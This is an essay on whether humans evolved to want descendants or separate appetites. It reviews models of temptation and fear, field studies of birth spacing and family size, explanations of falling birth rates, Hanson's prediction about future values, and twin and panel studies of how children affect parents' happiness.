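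Because the same want has to serve in many situations, it biases decisions in some of them. A hunter may be a good judge of a particular hunt, since he can observe how the movements of game change. He is a worse judge of whether he can safely skip a meal, since even many years of plenty don't rule out a famine next year. A very strong liking for meat would lead him to go on hunts that are too dangerous, while a weak one would make him too willing to leave meat uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels show that he does better if refusing food is unpleasant only when the food is in front of him. In one of their examples, the best total push towards accepting is 1/8 when the option is out of sight and 3/8 when it is in view, and a penalty for refusing accounts for the difference. This creates temptation, so people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry, and may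 put them away to avoid the struggle.

In this model, temptation raised fitness in the conditions in which it evolved, so it isn't a product of mismatch, though modern snacks may make it more harmful. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that a bias towards the present could have evolved for a similar reason. The pleasure of eating is immediate, while the costs and rewards of a hunt are more spread out, so giving extra weight to the present strengthens appetite mainly where people's judgement is worst.

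They explain some fears in the same way. Suppose that each crossing of a snake-infested swamp carries a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and that travellers who survive notice nothing. Eating a poisonous mushroom carries a two in 1,000 chance of death, and survivors become ill. Eating the mushroom once is more dangerous than crossing the swamp once, but someone who survives the mushroom will stop eating it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it, with a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A fear that persists when people think they know better is therefore more useful against snakes than against mushrooms.

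### Could a brain have fitness as its goal?

In these models, a wish for descendants alone is possible but usually a poor design. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) go further in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*. They criticize the idea that the mind can work out, in any situation, what will maximize inclusive fitness over the long term, and they call machinery that could do this "impossible, even in principle". For the supporting argument they point to older work, including a 1987 chapter that Cosmides and Tooby later revised extensively in *From Evolution to Adaptations to Behavior* (1995).

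Part of their case is that, without inborn suspicions, people would have too many possibilities to consider. People who feel sick immediately suspect their last meal. Without an inborn suspicion about the cause, they would have to consider everything they had recently done, seen, smelt or thought, alone and in combination. Just 20 possible causes, each of which may or may not have played a part, give more than a million combinations.

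People may also be unable to learn what they need to know from experience. Children of siblings are more likely to have serious defects, but many pregnancies between siblings end early, and a child's poor health could have many other causes, so hardly anyone could learn the danger from what they saw. Disgust at the thought of sex with a sibling prevents it without that knowledge. The disgust depends on cues that used to indicate kinship, such as growing up in the same household.

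Finally, Tooby and Cosmides argue that no general test of success correlates with fitness in every area of life. The qualities that make food good have little in common with those that make a good brother or a good campsite. A program has to choose food by criteria such as calories and friends by criteria such as kindness, so in their view each area needs its own standards.

The problems of too many possibilities and too little evidence count against a mind with no inborn knowledge, but not against a mind with a single goal. A brain could suspect recent meals, recognize snakes and identify kin, all in pursuit of grandchildren. The lack of a general test is a more direct problem for the single goal. A brain could use expected grandchildren to compare lunches and campsites only if it knew the exchange rates, such as how many calories justify a slightly higher risk of snakebite. If those rates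 have to be inborn anyway, the brain can apply them directly to food and snakes, and calculating grandchildren would add effort for little benefit. Separate wants still need some common scale, however. Tooby and Cosmides themselves note that a parent has to weigh fear of a python against the need to free a child from its coils.

Tyler objected to an earlier, broader version of the claim, in which Tooby and Cosmides said that probably no computational system could hold a goal such as having as many offspring as possible. He compared organisms with the chess computer Deep Blue, which executes instructions to find moves that lead to positions with a high expected score. Saying that it executes instructions explains how it works, and saying that it finds such moves explains what that work achieves, so both descriptions can be right. He added that organisms can't be certain of maximizing their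 fitness and can only try to maximize its expected value, like any other expected utility maximizer.

Tyler's objection to the broader version is right. Computers pursue goals they cannot be sure of reaching, and a woman could decide tomorrow to have as many grandchildren as possible and plan accordingly. Samuelson and Swinkels' result also implies that such a goal is coherent, since it would be the best one for a person with perfect understanding. But Tyler's objection doesn't apply to the 2015 claim about finding the best action in every situation, which Deep Blue could not do even in chess.

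The comparison also leaves out much of what makes reproduction difficult. Chess has exact rules and a clear result within hours, while a forager doesn't know the rules and may die before her last grandchild is born. A chess program will also sacrifice its queen as soon as it finds a forced win, because it scores pieces only as a means to winning, whereas people go on liking sugar after they learn it is harming them. The analogy therefore supports the as-if reading but offers little support for the literal one.

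### Why the wish for grandchildren is not stronger

Our ancestors' ignorance of genes cannot fully explain why humans lack a direct wish for fitness. It is a common explanation, since nobody can want what they have no idea of, but people in the ancestral environment could see and count their grandchildren. In the Swiss genealogies, the number of grandchildren predicted long-run genetic contribution far better than the number of births did, so a strong wish for grandchildren would have been a fairly good substitute for a wish for fitness.

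In an online forum discussion about whether evolution holds lessons for AI training, participants disagreed about why the wish for descendants is not stronger. One argued that selection can strengthen a motive only if people sometimes have it, act on it and do better as a result, and if some genetic change can increase it. Nobody had the idea of genetic fitness, so there was no desire for it that selection could strengthen. A critic replied that people did know about grandchildren, and that grandchildren were a better target than the jumble of motives people actually have. The critic felt happier imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but less happy imagining 100, and said that comfort, curiosity and status almost always outweighed motives to do with children. The critic thought that someone with the same abilities who simply tried to have as many grandchildren as possible would have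 higher fitness today, and probably would have in the past too. The other participant answered that a wish for surviving grandchildren may well have evolved to some degree, but people may not have acted on it, or may not have done better when they did.

One person's feelings about imaginary grandchildren are weak evidence about humans in general. But the critic also proposed four obstacles that could have kept the wish for descendants weak, and the theories above help in judging them.

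One obstacle is the **effort of thinking**. It may not have been worth working out, for example, how a friendship within the tribe would affect the expected number of grandchildren. Samuelson and Swinkels mention that brains use a lot of energy and that babies' large heads endanger mothers in childbirth. **Limited intelligence** is a related obstacle, since our ancestors may have been unable to make plans whose benefits would come only decades later. Neither obstacle matters much in simple cases, such as when a grandmother sees that a hungry grandchild should eat.

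The third obstacle is **evolutionary history**. Selection modifies brains that already exist, and hunger, sexual desire and attachment to the young are much older than the ability to think about grandchildren. Samuelson and Swinkels' point about marginal mistakes makes this obstacle more serious, because a new wish raises fitness only where it changes a decision for the better. If people already enjoy sex, love their children and help them when they become parents, a separate wish for grandchildren will often not change what they do.

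The last obstacle the critic raises is that genes affect goals only indirectly, so there may be no genetic change that strengthens the wish for more grandchildren. Tooby and Cosmides' account of snake fear suggests why. A brain can value distance from snakes only if it can recognize them, and snakes have a distinctive shape and way of moving, whereas a grandchild looks like any other child. A woman can still see her daughter give birth and nurse the baby, and these cues could produce affection for that baby. But a wish for more grandchildren would have to attach to something more abstract, including children who do not exist yet.

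The food-storage example suggests a further reason. A forager who cares more about offspring relies more on her own opinion of how to get them, which leaves out everything in s. Suppose a mutation doubled the weight she gives to offspring and left her liking for stored food unchanged, so that U = 2y + α. She would now choose (s + 2t)/5. When s = 3 and t = 0, she would store 0.6 units instead of 1, and her expected fitness would fall from −0.33 to −0.49. Averaged over all cases, her loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.36.

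This counts against the critic's view that counting grandchildren would probably have worked better in the past. The claim about the present is more plausible, because medicine and the study of nutrition have made people's judgement more reliable and changed conditions have made inherited tastes a worse guide.

The example cannot explain why the wish is as weak as the critic reported, because its forager cares about offspring from the start. Rayo and Robson's formula partly explains the weakness. In the formula, the wish for offspring has little influence on a choice when a person's own information is much less precise than the information behind her inherited tastes. A young forager's own information is very imprecise here, since she can hardly judge which of today's choices will bring her more grandchildren in 40 years.

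## Whether people's behaviour tracks descendants

According to the as-if reading of the fitness model, people in conditions like the ancestral ones behave much as they would if they wanted as many grandchildren as possible, even if they want food, status and friends for their own sake. This leads to two predictions that researchers can check against records of births and deaths. Family size should be close to the number that yields the most surviving descendants, and people with more food, land or cattle should have more descendants, since an agent who cared only about descendants would have no other use for wealth.

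Nobody can observe the ancestral environment, so the closest substitute is to study foragers and farmers with little medicine and no modern contraception. Industrial societies provide a different kind of test, because the as-if reading doesn't apply to them. Low birth rates there can show how far people's wants have diverged from what would give them the most descendants, but they can't show that the two never matched.

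### Birth spacing among foragers

Biologists can test the first prediction in birds by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, so that some parents have more chicks than they produced and others fewer. If the parents had laid the best number of eggs, the untouched broods should yield the most surviving young. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reports mixed results. In some species the enlarged broods do best. Kestrels with extra chicks raised more surviving young that season but were less likely to live to breed again, so they raised fewer over their lifetimes.

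Researchers can't move human babies between families, so they have to compare families that differ for their own reasons. Much of the early work looked at the gap between births. Suppose a woman has 20 fertile years. With a gap of two years she has ten children, and with a gap of four years she has five. If 80% of children survive after long gaps but only 35% after short ones, the long gaps give her more surviving children (4 against 3.5). If 60% survive after short gaps, those gaps give her more, with six survivors. Researchers therefore have to measure how much more often children die when births are close together.

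Nicholas Blurton Jones carried out such a test in 1986 with data on the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari. Short gaps between births reduced child survival so sharply that the long gaps !Kung women left appeared to be about the best available. This result fits the as-if reading. But later researchers looked at the total number of children a woman bore and found no sign that larger families lost a greater share of their children, even among the !Kung. The results may differ partly because siblings compete for their mother's milk when they are small, but as adults they share food, help with childcare and support one another in disputes.

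The Ache, foragers in Paraguay, were a harder case. Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado found in 1996 that short gaps between births were not nearly dangerous enough to justify the gaps Ache women left. By their figures, the women should have had children much faster. In a later chapter, *Inter-birth intervals*, Blurton Jones (2016) points out that Ache women are advised to feed the older child because there won't be enough milk for both. He notes that they follow this advice successfully, and that the time until the next birth has no significant effect on whether the older child dies.

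That could mean that short gaps are harmless. It could also mean that mothers have children close together when they can feed both, and wait when they can't. The records would then show little danger in short gaps, even though short gaps would have killed the children of the women who waited. Observational data can't easily distinguish these possibilities, and the as-if reading predicts the second.

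In the models in *Interbirth intervals* (Haig, 2014), the best gap also differs between members of the same family. A baby loses milk and attention when the next one arrives, and shares only half its genes with a full sibling, whereas the mother is equally related to both. Selection on genes in infants therefore generally favours a longer gap than selection on genes in mothers. Even if selection had shaped a family perfectly, its members might settle on a gap that isn't the best one for any of them.

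### Farmers and herders

The clearest support for the first prediction comes from the Dogon, farmers in Mali. In 2002 Beverly Strassmann and Brenda Gillespie reported that among Dogon women, more births meant more surviving children only up to a predicted maximum of about four survivors. The most common number of births was ten. *The life-history trade-off between fertility and child survival* (Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson, 2012) describes the Dogon as the only population with evidence that actual family sizes maximized the number of surviving children.

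The Dogon result depends on child mortality rising unusually steeply with family size. Each additional child in a family raised a child's odds of dying by 26%. To see roughly how much this matters, suppose an only child has a 10% chance of dying and the odds of death rise by a fixed percentage with each further child.

| Children born | Survivors if odds rise 26% per child | Survivors if odds rise 5% per child |
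|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 5.0 | 10.1 |

Having more than ten children leads to fewer descendants under the steeper penalty, but under the milder one a woman gains descendants by having children for as long as she can.

Most populations seem to resemble the last column more than the middle one. In Lawson, Alvergne and Gibson's analysis of national surveys from sub-Saharan Africa, women had far fewer children than the estimated best number, even in the country with the highest mortality, where almost one child in four died before the age of five. The surveys relied on mothers' memories of past births, while the Dogon study was small but followed families over time and allowed for more of the differences between them. The Dogon result may differ because the Dogon are unusual or because researchers measured them best.

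The follow-up study *Cooperation and competition in a cliff-dwelling people* (Strassmann 2011) supports the claim that Dogon children disadvantage one another. It tracked the growth and survival of 1,700 children and found that siblings competed for resources instead of helping each other.

Some costs of a large family appear only when the children try to marry. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder studied these costs among the Kipsigis of Kenya, who farm and keep livestock. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson cite her work in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (2012) as part of the evidence that family sizes in traditional societies come close to a local optimum. They also cite *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (2008), in which Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa used church registers to count each woman's children and grandchildren in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century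 Finland.

Among east African herders, a man needs livestock from his family to marry, and men with many brothers have fewer children. Because daughters don't inherit, having more sisters doesn't lower the number of children a woman has, and sometimes raises it. A land reform in Ethiopia created something close to an experiment. In families that inherited land in the usual way, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. Where the government had redistributed the land, siblings made little difference.

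But in their review, Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (the latter also studied the Kipsigis) conclude that parents who faced this problem usually went on having children and favoured some over others, for instance by leaving everything to the eldest son. When many children die young, a couple who stop after one healthy heir may end up with none. They found little evidence that anyone before the modern decline in births limited family size to leave more descendants, apart from avoiding very short gaps between children.

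The simplest version of the first prediction therefore fails in most of the populations studied, where women had fewer children than would have maximized the number of survivors. This would count against the as-if reading if they had given up descendants for something they wanted more, but other explanations are at least as likely. Each birth can kill the mother, which ends her reproduction and endangers the children she already has. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that an imaginary organism that reproduced at the maximum rate, which biologists call a "Darwinian demon", would not succeed in the real world. A woman may also lack the energy to have another child. Undernourishment, hard work and long breastfeeding all make conception less likely, and Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that this probably protects the mother until conditions improve.

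These bodily controls are a problem for both sides of the argument. If hunger and breastfeeding set the gap between births, a well-chosen gap is evidence of how selection shaped women's bodies but little evidence of what women want. The Dogon result has the same limitation, although Dogon attitudes to large families are at least consistent with the result. In 2010 an American aid programme made condoms and cheap hormonal contraceptives available, but Strassmann reports no demand for them in the countryside.

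The second prediction is more accurate in pre-industrial societies. Goodman and colleagues note that in a range of these societies, more successful men had more children.

### Wealth and family size in industrial societies

According to Liu and Lummaa (2013), Daniel Vining challenged evolutionary explanations of human behaviour in 1986 by pointing out that high-status families no longer turned their extra resources into extra children in societies where birth rates were falling or had already fallen. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, researchers who apply evolutionary models to behaviour came to assume that people in such societies were unlikely to be maximizing fitness, and so studied these people less than they might have.

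Later evidence is more mixed than Vining's challenge suggests. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that in a group of Chilean women past childbearing age, who had 2.7 children on average, those of higher social position had fewer. The pattern can differ between men and women. In *Salaries, degrees, and babies*, an analysis of Japanese surveys of people born between 1943 and 1975, men with a university degree were more likely than other men to have children in every birth group except the oldest. Among women born between 1956 and 1970, graduates were less likely to have children, and there was no clear difference among women born before 1953 or after 1970. Success still seems to help some men become fathers, but it doesn't lead to the large families we would expect if the second prediction held in rich countries.

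A defender of the model could reply that having fewer children can lead to more descendants later. Rich parents might have two children instead of six because well-educated children will be better placed to have families of their own. Several mathematical models show that this is possible. To test whether it happens, researchers need to count grandchildren or later descendants.

In 1995, Hillard Kaplan, Jane Lancaster and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether behaviour tracks descendants, using men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Goodman and colleagues place it among the studies in which children from small families did better in education or wealth but were no more likely to survive and did not have more children themselves. However, the study used a convenience sample of only men and followed only one generation of offspring, so it would have missed any benefit that took longer to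 appear.

Goodman and colleagues designed their Swedish study to catch such delayed benefits. It began with 13,672 babies, nearly all those born alive at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. The researchers used Swedish registers to trace the babies' descendants to the end of 2009, by which time almost all of the original group's grandchildren had been born. They recorded the size and social position of each baby's family, then compared school marks, university entry, income, survival, marriage and number of children in three successive generations.

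Children from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more, were much more likely to enter university, and had incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The advantage was greatest in families that were already well off, and most of it was still detectable, though smaller, among the great-grandchildren of the original parents.

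None of this led to more descendants. Coming from a small family did not raise the number of children people had in any later generation. The researchers also estimated the original babies' long-term fitness by adding up the children each living descendant could still expect to have, weighted by relatedness. The estimate rose almost linearly with the number of children a person had and did not level off even for the largest families, whether people came from higher-status or lower-status homes. People had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than the number that would have maximized their fitness.

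This is strong evidence against the idea that small modern families are a long-term investment in descendants. The data come from one region of one country with a generous welfare state, and parents who chose large families may have differed from others in ways the registers didn't record. But those differences would have to mask a very large benefit of small families, because someone with two children would need to gain enough in later generations to overtake someone with four. After two further generations, there was no sign of this.

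The study also shows that counting descendants too early can mislead. The poorer families seemed to have more descendants when the researchers counted the original babies' great-grandchildren, but not when they counted grandchildren. The poorer families had children a year or so earlier in each generation, so more of their great-grandchildren had been born by 2009. Having children earlier is an advantage in a growing population, but when each person has fewer than about two children, as here, shorter generations may only make a family line die out sooner.

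### Why birth rates fell

Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, writes that the large fertility declines that accompanied rising living standards are perhaps the biggest challenge for any model of fertility. People had fewer children just as they became able to feed more of them. The decline became visible in most of Europe and North America between 1880 and 1920, though in France it began around 1800. Much of Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985.

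**Contraception** is the explanation that would require the least change to the as-if reading of the fitness model. For most of human history, people who sought sex and cared for the babies that followed would have had plenty of descendants. Contraception lets them have sex without the babies, so people could still have the same ambitions that once led to large families. Pérusse argued in 1993, from a survey of men in Quebec, that higher-status men still had more opportunities to father children but, because of contraception and monogamy, did not have more children.

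This explanation fits poorly with the timing, because birth rates in Europe fell decades before the contraceptive pill existed. Couples can limit births without new technology, for example by withdrawal or abstinence. Among the Dogon, by contrast, contraceptives arrived but rural people did not want them. Contraception makes it easier to have a small family, but it doesn't explain why people would want one. If that wish can arise without modern technology, the as-if reading also needs an explanation of why it did not reduce the number of descendants in the past.

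Parents may have fewer children so that they can **invest more in each**. *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) starts from the idea that parents' income, divided by what they spend on each child, limits how many children they can raise. Parents with 60 units to spend can raise six children at 10 units each, but only two if schooling raises the cost to 30. If their spending per child then rises in proportion to their income, they can still raise only two, however rich they become.

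Among foragers, the argument goes, this process limited itself. All wealth was food, and a well-fed woman conceived more easily, so a family that became richer also had more babies. Money, land and diplomas have no such effect on the body. Parents who respond to the high returns on skill by spending more on education, for themselves and then for their children, can therefore keep doing so long after it has stopped adding descendants. They also start having children later. Kaplan and colleagues think that many educated people have fewer children than they wanted because their fertility declined during the years they spent training and looking for a suitable partner.

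The Swedish results fit this account well, as does a British survey in which mothers described the financial cost of each child. Lawson and Mace (2010) found that poorer and less educated mothers felt the cost of a second child most, but that beyond two children, wealthier and better-educated mothers reported the greatest cost. *Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* found that families in a rural part of Spain who limited their births had taller children on average. Parents in these places gained something from having fewer children, even if it was not more descendants.

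This explanation is also compatible with the as-if reading, but it requires a stronger assumption. Humans must have evolved a tendency to have fewer children when each one needs more investment, and that tendency must now be misfiring. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder object that the tendency should then be visible in societies that resemble ancestral ones, where they find little sign of it. Herders didn't stop at two children, and those with too many sons gave the cattle to one of them. If the objection is right, modern parents are doing something new, and defenders of the as-if reading can't simply describe it as an old strategy in an unfamiliar environment.

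**Competition for status** may also lead people to have fewer children. In the past, wealth and rank helped people to marry and to keep their children alive, so people who pursued them would have left more descendants. Today nearly all children survive, and few people are too poor to have any. But people still seek status, and this takes years that they could have spent raising children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder point out that, unlike the investment theory, this explains why many people build up wealth and have no children at all, since they have no offspring to invest in.

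Status fits the model if it is treated as a proxy, as sugar is. But then observers trying to predict what the lawyer will do should ask what will raise her standing, because asking what will give her grandchildren would mislead them. The model would explain where her ambition came from but would no longer describe it.

**Cultural transmission** is harder to reconcile with the model. People learn from others what a normal family looks like, when to marry and what they owe their children. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder suggest that parents imitate the most prestigious people around them, who in modern societies often spend heavily on a few children. Relatives can instead encourage people to have more children. *Family and Fertility* reports that British women with one young child were more likely to have a second if they had more help from relatives and more exposure to their influence, even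 after the researchers allowed for social and economic differences.

Imitation may itself be an adaptation, since it lets people live in the Arctic or make poisonous plants edible without working out the methods themselves. But Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, note that theorists also use cultural transmission to explain how arbitrary or damaging ideas spread. They add that people often frown on those who don't follow their community's practices. A couple might stop at two children because a third would seem odd, even if they could afford another and would have loved it.

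If copying others raised fitness on average in the past, the as-if reading is compatible with this too, but it then predicts very little. What people want will depend on whom they copy, so one group could want two children and another ten, even with the same genes and resources. The historical reading could still explain why people copy, but not the particular wish for a small family, which would exist because neighbours had it and not because it once raised anyone's number of descendants.

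These explanations can all be true at once, and probably are to some degree. Couples compete for status partly through their children's education, they learn from their neighbours how much education is enough, and contraception makes it easy to limit family size accordingly. The evidence rules out only the claim that small families are good for fitness. The as-if reading can still be reconciled with the decline in fertility, but it then loses most of its ability to predict what people in rich countries will do.

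### Selection now

Selection continues because people still differ in how many children they have. Each additional child also makes a larger relative difference when families are small. A third child adds 50% to a family with two children, while a ninth adds 12.5% to a family with eight.

Contraception may have strengthened selection for wanting children. When sex reliably led to babies, a separate wish for children had little effect on fitness. Now that people can choose whether to have children, that wish affects fitness much more, so it should spread if it is partly heritable.

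How fast this happens depends on heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. In the simplest model, a trait's average changes each generation by its heritability multiplied by the strength of selection. Suppose parents, counted once for each child, want children 0.2 standard deviations more than their generation's average. If heritability is 20%, the average desire for children will rise by 0.04 standard deviations per generation. A rise of one standard deviation would take 25 generations, or about 700 years.

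The Swedish records suggest that family size passes only weakly from parents to children. People from families of seven or more had 0.05 standard deviations more children than those from families of one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. They had 0.11 standard deviations more grandchildren. These figures adjust for social position but don't separate the effects of genes and upbringing. They measure family size rather than desire for children, in a generation that had less control over births than people have now. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they could not tell whether any of these differences were producing genetic change.

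Researchers have consistently found that selection favours having a first child earlier, in both traditional and modern populations. A study of American women also found selection for shorter height and for lower cholesterol and blood pressure. Such studies use the number of children as a stand-in for long-term fitness, and Goodman and colleagues' results support this method. But people could have a first child earlier because they marry young, leave school early or are careless with contraception, rather than because they want children more. Selection would favour any of these behaviours if they led to more descendants.

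Families can also pass on a preference for many children by teaching it. Suppose that 5% of a population belongs to a group that averages three children per woman, and everyone else averages 1.6. If all the children keep their parents' way of life, the group becomes the majority in five generations. If a fifth of each generation leaves and adopts the smaller family size, becoming the majority takes 11. If 47% or more leave, the group's share of the population never grows. Upbringing can therefore change a population much faster than genes can, but only if enough of the children stay in the group.

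### Hanson's prediction

In *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson extends this reasoning much further into the future, predicting that distant descendants will directly value having more descendants. He argues that environments will keep changing and will differ from one another, so fixed tastes will often stop fitting them. Creatures that hold the goal of having more descendants in a simple, abstract form can instead work out what will serve it wherever they are.

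Hanson thinks this will hold whether the descendants are biological or artificial, and whatever kind of society they live in. If a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who are good at gaining influence over it. If whole communities reproduce as units, selection will favour communities that value their own reproduction. He also applies the argument to culture. A habit that spreads for a while but reduces the reproduction of the people and practices that carry it will eventually decline with them. On this view, someone who builds a bridge for the public good in a way that reduces his own long-term reproduction makes future bridge-builders rarer.

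The theory of why people have separate wants gives Hanson some support. Samuelson and Swinkels found that a person who fully understood her world would do best to care only about descendants, and that appetites help make up for ignorance. Better knowledge should therefore weaken the case for appetites. But the result requires near-perfect understanding, which is harder to reach in fast-changing environments. A taste that selection can adjust in small steps may keep its advantage over an abstract goal for a very long time.

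Selection also favours having more children whatever the motive. A strong delight in babies or a religious duty to marry young could produce as many descendants as a deliberate plan to maximize them, with much less thought. So far, the people best equipped to plan have not used their abilities this way. In the Japanese surveys, women with degrees had fewer children than other women in several age groups, and none of the Swedish evidence suggests that education made people better at maximizing descendants. Hanson could fairly reply that these data cover only a few generations, while the prediction is about the distant future.

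A reader of Hanson's essay objected that human cultures have varied far more than human genes, and much too quickly for evolution to explain. Values may therefore change direction many times before selection affects them much. Hanson would reply that selection acts on cultures too, but it can do so only if values pass reliably from one generation to the next, as the arithmetic of people leaving a large-family group shows.

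Hanson allows that he could be wrong in two ways. There may be many stable arrangements, and in some of them maximizing reproduction might also serve other values, though he doubts that anyone could maintain such an arrangement for long. Humanity could also stop evolution or slow it greatly. He thinks this would take a strong government over all of civilization, would last only until that civilization met others that were still expanding, and would risk slow decay in the meantime, so he doesn't consider it worthwhile. Another reader didn't mind the prediction, and remarked that a disturbing future is not necessarily dystopian.

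## How having children changes reported happiness

*Partner + Children = Happiness?* (Kohler, Behrman and Skytthe, 2005) used a 2002 Danish Twin Registry survey to compare life satisfaction between identical twins whose family lives differed. A first child raised satisfaction substantially. Further children lowered it for women and made no difference for men. Among twins aged 50 to 70, having had children made no detectable difference for either sex.

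The estimated gain from a first child depends on whether researchers adjust for living with a partner. Parents are more likely than childless people to live with a partner, and in Kohler and colleagues' study of twins, those who did were much more satisfied. When the researchers adjusted for this, women still gained from a first child but men did not. The adjustment may remove part of the child's effect, because a child can help keep a couple together, and some of a father's satisfaction may come from that.

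Before this adjustment, men's gain in happiness from a first-born son was almost 75% larger than their gain from a first-born daughter. Penn Today's *One baby or two?* (2006) misreported this as a son making fathers 75% happier than a daughter did. Marginal Revolution's *How many children should you have?* (2007) says mothers of one child are about 20% happier than childless women, but such percentages depend on where the scale starts. The World Database of Happiness records that the twins chose among four answers, from "not satisfied at all" to "very satisfied", and that the researchers merged the lowest two and scored the result 0, 1 or 2. A rise from 1.40 to 1.68 is 20% on that scale, but the same rise would be about 8% if the answers were scored 2, 3 and 4. The order of the groups is more informative. Mothers of one child were happiest, followed by mothers of several children and then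 childless women.

About half of the 3,226 twins Kohler and colleagues studied gave the top answer, "very satisfied". A woman who gives that answer when she has one child can't report any improvement after a second, so the scale could have hidden a gain. It is less likely to have produced the fall they found among women.

### What comparing twins removes

Comparing parents with childless people can mislead, even in a very large survey. Suppose cheerful people rate their lives 8 and gloomy people 6, whether or not they have children. If 70% of parents are cheerful but only 30% of childless people are, parents will average 7.4 and childless people 6.6, so children will seem to add 0.8 points although they add nothing. Several studies cited in *The Wished-For Children* (Huebener and Odermatt, 2025) did find that happier couples were more likely to become parents.

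Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same upbringing. Let F stand for everything that a pair shares, K for a twin's number of children and e for everything that affects only that twin. If each child adds b, a twin's satisfaction is

H = F + bK + e

Subtracting one twin's satisfaction from the other's gives

H₁ − H₂ = b(K₁ − K₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

F cancels out, so an inherited cheerful temperament can't be mistaken for an effect of children. The estimate of b comes only from twin pairs with different numbers of children.

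Comparing twins doesn't remove the e terms. Myrskylä and Margolis (2014), in *Happiness*, point out that twins may have had different experiences as adults that affected both their satisfaction and their families. If one sister met a kind man and had a child with him, while the other's fiancé left her, the comparison would count some of the happiness that came from the man as an effect of the child. The survey also questioned the twins only once, so it can't show whether the happier sister had been happier all along.

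### Before and after a first birth

Panel studies deal with part of this problem by interviewing the same people year after year. Comparing parents with their earlier selves removes the effect of stable traits such as temperament, much as the twin study removes the effect of shared genes. Myrskylä and Margolis followed 4,513 people in Germany and 2,689 in Britain who had a first child during the surveys. They compared each person's answers with their own answers from four to five years before the birth, adjusting for age and calendar year. The table gives the average change in points on a scale from 0 to 10.

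| Time of interview | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 years before the birth | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| 1 year before | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| First interview after the birth | +0.32 | +0.47 |
| 1–2 years after | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| 3–4 years after | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| 5–9 years after | +0.02 | +0.15 |
| 10 or more years after | +0.02 | +0.13 |

Starting one to two years after the birth, none of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Women's reported happiness rose more than men's around the birth and then fell more, but in the long run the sexes did not differ.

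Taken at face value, the German estimates add up to about the same as being one point more satisfied for 15 months. This total covers 22 years, from three years before the birth to 18 years after it, and half of the gain comes from the year before the birth and the year of the birth.

The two countries' surveys asked different questions. Germans rated their satisfaction with life. The main British question asked whether people had recently felt reasonably happy, with answers ranging from much less to more happy "than usual". A mother whose happiness rose permanently would eventually see her new state as usual, and her answers would fall back even though her happiness had not. A separate British question about life satisfaction gave a similar path, as did the German one, which suggests that this flaw in the main British question was not serious.

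Much of the rise came before the birth. Myrskylä and Margolis suggest that it partly reflects finding a partner, planning a life together and looking forward to the child. Four or five years before the birth, many of these people may not have met the other parent. The measured change therefore depends on the starting point. One to two years after the birth, German parents were 0.05 points more satisfied than in that early period, but 0.25 points less satisfied than in the year before the birth. In Britain, the corresponding fall was 0.39 points.

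Other researchers reached gloomier conclusions from the same two surveys. According to *Rational transformative decision-making*, Clark and colleagues (2008) and Clark and Georgellis (2013) found that parents' satisfaction fell below its earlier level by the time the child was about two, and stayed there. Differences in method could explain the disagreement. Both studies averaged over first and later births, so any disappointment with a third child would have lowered the result. Clark and colleagues also used separate equations for the years before and after the birth, which gave them two baselines instead of one.

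*Mental health penalties of having a child* reports that Chinese women's life satisfaction fell immediately after their first child and had not recovered ten years later, while men's hardly changed. The researchers measured change from the year before the birth, but the choice of starting point matters less in China because satisfaction had been about the same in earlier years. The women's loss was therefore not simply the end of a temporary rise during pregnancy. It suggests that the return to normal seen in Europe may not hold for parents everywhere.

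*Happiness and Second Births*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, reports an average loss of 1.4 units on the happiness scale in the first year of parenthood compared with the two years before the birth. That is a bigger drop than international studies find for unemployment or the death of a partner, and more than a third of parents lost two units or more. The average is hard to reconcile with *Parental Well-being Surrounding First Birth as a Determinant of Further Parity Progression*, which covers 2,016 German parents and found that satisfaction in the year after the birth was only 0.1 to 0.2 points below its level three to five years before. The 1.4 units probably describe how far each parent fell from a high point, which ordinary ups and downs would inflate, so the figure shouldn't be read as the average effect of having a baby.

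### Second and third children

Myrskylä and Margolis tracked second and third births in the same way, allowing for the effects of earlier births. Satisfaction also rose before and around a second birth, but by less. *Children's Sex and the Happiness of Parents* puts the increase at about half that for a first birth, which would be roughly 0.16 points in Germany. Satisfaction did not rise with a third birth, and it gradually fell in the years after.

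The result for third births is the least certain. The German data include only 536 of them, about one for every eight first births, and the trend in happiness around them was not statistically different from the trends for first and second births. The downward drift might therefore be chance. Kohler and colleagues, using another method, also found no benefit from a third child, but they found none from a second either.

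*A first glance into the black box of life satisfaction surrounding childbearing* reports a result closer to the Danish one. Both parents were more satisfied than before in the year of a first birth, but not in the year of a second. Satisfaction then fell significantly for both mothers and fathers.

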